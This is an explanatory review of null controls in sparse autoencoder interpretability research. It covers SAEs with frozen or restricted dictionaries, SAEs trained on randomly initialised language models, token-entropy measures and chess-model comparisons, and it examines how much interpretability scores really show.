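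*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were positive by chance. In harder cases, a result is well above chance but no better than the same method gets from a network with random weights.

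Some tests even favour an answer that contains no information. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example from physics, where a simplified description of a system is supposed to predict its own future. A description that replaces every state with zero does this perfectly. It passed such a test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for numerical reasons.

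A control also helps determine how much of a score comes from training. Suppose guessing scores 0.50, a fully trained SAE scores 0.72, and an SAE with one part left random scores 0.69. Training that part accounts for only 0.03 of the 0.22 above guessing. The other 0.19 could still come from what the rest of the SAE learned, so the interpretation depends on which part is random.

### Three restricted SAEs

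Korznikov and colleagues ran controls of this kind on real activations. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B, and SAEs with 131,072 latents on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens. For each ordinary SAE, they also trained three restricted versions on the same data in the same order.

The frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, and training changes only the encoder. In the main comparison, the researchers drew the decoder's directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so they weren't entirely arbitrary. The frozen encoder keeps its random directions, so training can adjust only the latents' thresholds and the decoder. The soft-frozen decoder's directions can change, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

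The table shows the results for layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160. In cells with two numbers, the first is for BatchTopK and the second is for JumpReLU. The interpretability scores are for BatchTopK only.

| SAE | Explained variance | Automated interpretability | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.73 / 0.74 |
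| Frozen decoder | 0.57 / 0.58 | plotted only | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 / 0.61 | plotted only | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.64 / 0.62 |

Korznikov and colleagues plot the two missing averages but don't state their values. They report that about 30 per cent of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Some of the restricted SAEs' latents even looked abstract, such as one for expressions about future events and deadlines.

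### What the headline numbers compare

According to the paper's summary, the baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But no single baseline achieved all three scores. The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the RAVEL figure from the soft-frozen one, which scored only 0.66 on probing. The two fully frozen versions did clearly worse than fully trained SAEs on reconstruction and RAVEL.

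Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a trained encoder, so its good probing score doesn't show that random latents detect concepts well. The frozen encoder is the stricter control here because its latents read random directions. Even so, it scored 0.64, and its margin over guessing was about 62 per cent of the trained SAE's.

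One reason is that the test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, which makes chance matches likely. Another is that each latent is active on only about 0.2 per cent of tokens on average. If similar texts have similar activations, the few tokens whose activations extend furthest along a random direction will often have something in common. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that the strongest examples for random directions in BERT showed coherent patterns about as often as those for neurons.

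RAVEL uses both the encoder and the decoder. It also learns from examples which latents to copy, which helps even a poor dictionary score higher. Useless edits can score 0.5, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely better than useless, while the trained SAE's 0.72 is clearly better. On this layer, RAVEL can therefore be used to detect whether the decoder has learned anything.

On the other two layers, the comparison is less informative. Each cell gives explained variance, probing and RAVEL, in that order, for BatchTopK:

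| SAE | Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 | Llama 3 8B, layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.89 / 0.81 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.77 / 0.53 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.81 / 0.76 / 0.51 | 0.70 / 0.75 / 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.56 / 0.73 / 0.49 | 0.43 / 0.69 / 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.56 / 0.72 / 0.49 | 0.42 / 0.71 / 0.49 |

The restricted SAEs get nearly the same RAVEL score as the fully trained ones here, but only because the fully trained ones do poorly, scoring barely above 0.5.

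The researchers repeated the training with three seeds. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for RAVEL. Three seeds are too few to detect small differences, so the other 19 comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

### How much a soft-frozen latent can learn

The soft-frozen decoder produced most of the close matches, so the argument depends heavily on whether its directions are still effectively random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If s is a latent's start and u is a feature's direction perpendicular to it, the latent can move to

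v = 0.8s + 0.6u,

which has length one and a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 represents a great deal of learning.

Several latents together can match u more closely than one can alone. If four latents whose starting directions are perpendicular all turn towards u and are equally active, their sum is 2.4u plus a random part of length 1.6. The cosine similarity of that sum with u is 0.83.

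Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, but a latent could still have turned most of the way toward it. The paper also describes the changes as "vanishingly small", which doesn't fit a turn of 37 degrees.

They also tried stricter limits. The table below shows the results, along with those for the frozen decoder and the one that could move freely. All five decoders started from directions drawn uniformly from the sphere, which is why the frozen decoder's scores differ from those above.

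| Required similarity with the start | Possible similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The largest jump comes from allowing any movement at all, though the researchers emphasise how little probing and RAVEL change between 0.80 and 0.95. A turn of 18 degrees, the most that the 0.95 limit permits, closes about three fifths of the gap in explained variance and three quarters of the gap in RAVEL. So the soft-frozen SAE could still have learned something. Its results show that a latent can be far from any feature's exact direction and still do well on these tests, which is a weaker claim than saying that random directions do well.

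On probing, however, the completely frozen decoder scored slightly higher than all three decoders that could move a little, so this test provides almost no evidence about whether the decoder's directions are right.

### The lazy training hypothesis

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design because of how a JumpReLU SAE behaved early in ordinary training. After 5 per cent of the steps, it already explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their random initial values. They suggest that SAEs may be in a "lazy training" regime, in which a network reduces its loss by making small adjustments to its random initial weights. The encoder would then mostly learn which random directions to combine, and the SAE wouldn't need to discover features.

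The observation covers only the first tenth of training, though, and a direction could still turn towards a feature later. Results from different seeds also count against the hypothesis as a general account. If latents in two separate SAEs both moved towards the same feature u but kept a similarity of 0.8 with their starting directions, s₁ and s₂, they would be 0.8s₁ + 0.6u and 0.8s₂ + 0.6u. Since s₁ and s₂ are nearly perpendicular, the two latents would have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Yet 42 per cent of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's two SAEs matched at 0.7 or above, so those latents must have moved much further from their starts.

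Paulo and Belrose used a smaller model and trained for 16 times as many tokens, so lazy training might still describe shorter runs or the latents that don't reappear. Korznikov and colleagues don't claim to have confirmed the mechanism. They call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm", and advise researchers to read the gap on each score separately, which fits their data better than the word "match" does.

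### SAEs for models that never learned anything

A different control leaves the SAE alone and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
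|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Step 0 | Original random values | Original random values |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Trained | Random, with the trained mean and variance |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Trained |

A token's embedding is the vector the model receives for it as input. In the first four versions, a given token always has the same embedding. In the noise control, its embedding varies between occurrences, so the activations no longer depend on the text.

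For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used its descriptions to take the fuzzing test. In Pythia 6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs for the trained and random models also explained broadly similar amounts of variance. Heap and colleagues got similar results when they trained SAEs on ten times as much text for two models.

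The difference was larger in the smallest models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that interpretability scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. SAE size may be part of the reason. With 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for Pythia 6.9B had about 262,000 latents, enough for several per token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The SAE for the smallest model had about 33,000, too few for one per token.

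The interpretability score wasn't very sensitive to the SAE either. For Pythia 1B, an SAE with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed activations much worse than the standard one, but its latents got similar interpretability scores.

### Latents for single tokens

Heap and colleagues expected the trained models to have more abstract latents, and their examples suggest why the random models scored so well. One latent in a random model was active on "tasks", another on "small", and a third on "Stark", whether in "Starkville", "Stark Raving" or "Tony Stark". The explainer described the "tasks" latent as being about responsibilities and jobs, often in a professional setting. A scorer could succeed with that description without anyone noticing that the latent tracked only one word.

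To measure this, the researchers calculated how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's activity that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ.

A latent that is active only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on four different tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers. In random models, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

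High entropy is a sign of quality only in combination with a good interpretability score, because the noise control had high entropy in every layer. In random models, latents that were active on many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that were active on many tokens and had accurate descriptions. Those latents are much better candidates for something the model learned, but they don't show up in an average over all latents.

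Even so, a latent that responds to a single token might be a real variable in a trained model, and a latent with high entropy might only reflect a topic in the text. Entropy measures how far a latent's activations extend beyond individual words, but it doesn't measure whether later layers use the latent.

### How structure in text survives random weights

A network with random weights has readable latents because its input text is already organised. Each token occurs in only a small share of positions, and all its occurrences start from the same vector. The residual stream carries that vector forward while the random layers add to it.

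Multiplying by random weights doesn't destroy this kind of structure. If an activation x is a sum of a few directions dᵢ with strengths zᵢ, then

Wx = W(Σ zᵢdᵢ) = Σ zᵢ(Wdᵢ).

The directions have changed, but the same few strengths still describe the activation. An SAE can therefore learn the new directions Wdᵢ, even though W is untrained.

Real networks also have non-linear steps, so Heap and colleagues tried a small example. They generated three sparse features, compressed them into two dimensions and passed the result through a random two-layer network. When plotted, the inputs formed one arm for each feature. The outputs still formed arms, with fewer points between them.

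Random networks might also create sparse structure. In another experiment, the researchers gave a random network either sparse data or Gaussian noise. SAEs could represent the sparse inputs much more efficiently than the noise, but this gap was much smaller for the network's outputs. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or creating it matters more in language models. Created structure alone can't make latents readable, however, because descriptions of latents were hardly better than guessing in the noise control, which passed random vectors through a whole trained model. Latents seem to be readable only if the same token enters the model as the same vector each time.

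Heimersheim's Wikipedia example raised the same worry. A random model has learned nothing from the text, so any information about language in the latents must come from the text itself.

### Replies and other settings

In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one commenter reported that interpretability researchers thought the result was valid but partly due to the scoring method. The commenter wasn't surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than the model. The criticism of the scoring method seems fair, but it supports Heap and colleagues' main conclusion, which is about the scores. They say that SAEs may find more in trained models than in random ones.

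They also mention a more philosophical defence. A random network does perform a simple computation, since it carries the structure of its input forward, and an SAE might describe that computation correctly. On this view, the "tasks" latent isn't a mistake. But then an SAE can get a good interpretability score on a model that has no learned variables, so the score can't support a claim that the SAE found some.

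Board games give a different result. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* collects the relevant numbers from the study of chess models by Karvonen and colleagues:

| Source of the activations | Best coverage by an SAE | Best board reconstruction by an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Trained chess model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Random model of the same design | 0.11 | 0.01 |

For chess, the control makes the scores more credible. The position of a piece usually can't be read from a single move, so a random network can't easily make it available. Heap and colleagues add that useful chess concepts may not be rare in the way words are.

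Some chess properties are easier to guess, though. Probes on a random model scored 0.89 for castling rights, which can be partly inferred from the number of moves played. SAEs also scored 0.52 for board reconstruction in the first layer, where probes find little information about the board. Excluding pieces on their starting squares lowered that score to 0.01. So even within one game, researchers need a separate control for each property.

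### Controls in later work

Researchers have begun to include these controls in their own papers. For example, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compares representations in different networks. It uses randomly initialised SAEs to check whether the networks appear more similar just because SAE outputs are sparser and have more dimensions.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for concepts in the raw dimensions of language models, without SAEs, and repeats the search on random models:

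| Model | Score with trained weights | Score with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 |

Guessing would score 0.5. Measuring the margin from the random models' scores instead shrinks it by about a third for Qwen and by half for Mistral, but a substantial part remains. The paper attributes the random models' scores to similarities between token embeddings, the same kind of structure that Heap and colleagues describe. An unsupervised search of the random models found only one "feature", in Mistral, which responded to an incoherent set of tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

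Training also changes many things in a model at once, so doing better than a fully random model doesn't show which changes mattered. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests more specific controls, such as randomising one block of layers, rotating a representation or using a partly trained model, though it calls passing such tests "a low bar". A latent that appears in all of these controls probably depends on something simpler than the computation researchers want to explain.

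### Which tests the controls reach

The two kinds of control weaken different evidence. Restricting the SAE casts most doubt on single-latent probing. Randomising the language model casts most doubt on average interpretability scores and on reconstruction as a sign that a model has learned something. Neither control affects tests on synthetic data.

Random dictionaries seem unlikely to reproduce the agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, because two decoders frozen at different random directions would hardly match. SAEs trained on an untrained model probably could, because if that model has a direction for "tasks", separate SAEs could all find it. Their agreement would then show only that the direction was in the activations.

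Interventions are more reliable tests when they target a specific behaviour. A random model can't spell "short" or work out that Mary receives the milk, so an ablation has no correct answer to disrupt. Deleting a latent would still change the model's output, so a test that only measures whether the output changes would be too easy to pass. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, random dictionaries come close to trained ones on several general scores but do worse when researchers try to control a particular task with a few latents.

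A score that passes a null test may still provide little information about an individual latent. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* trained SAEs on two Pythia models and labelled each latent with the next token that was most over-represented when the latent was active. A latent passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. None of the 16 artificial latents, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real latents, met this threshold, so the score passed the null test.

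The paper then deleted strongly enriched latents on new text. A label counted as supported if the deletion harmed predictions of the labelled token significantly more than other predictions. The test supported the labels of 45 per cent of the latents, compared with 0.5 per cent for control latents that were active about as often. The 45 per cent figure ranged from 24 to 58 per cent across layers and models. Some of the other latents may have had backups that hid the effect of deleting them, and others may have been active before a certain token without helping the model to predict it.
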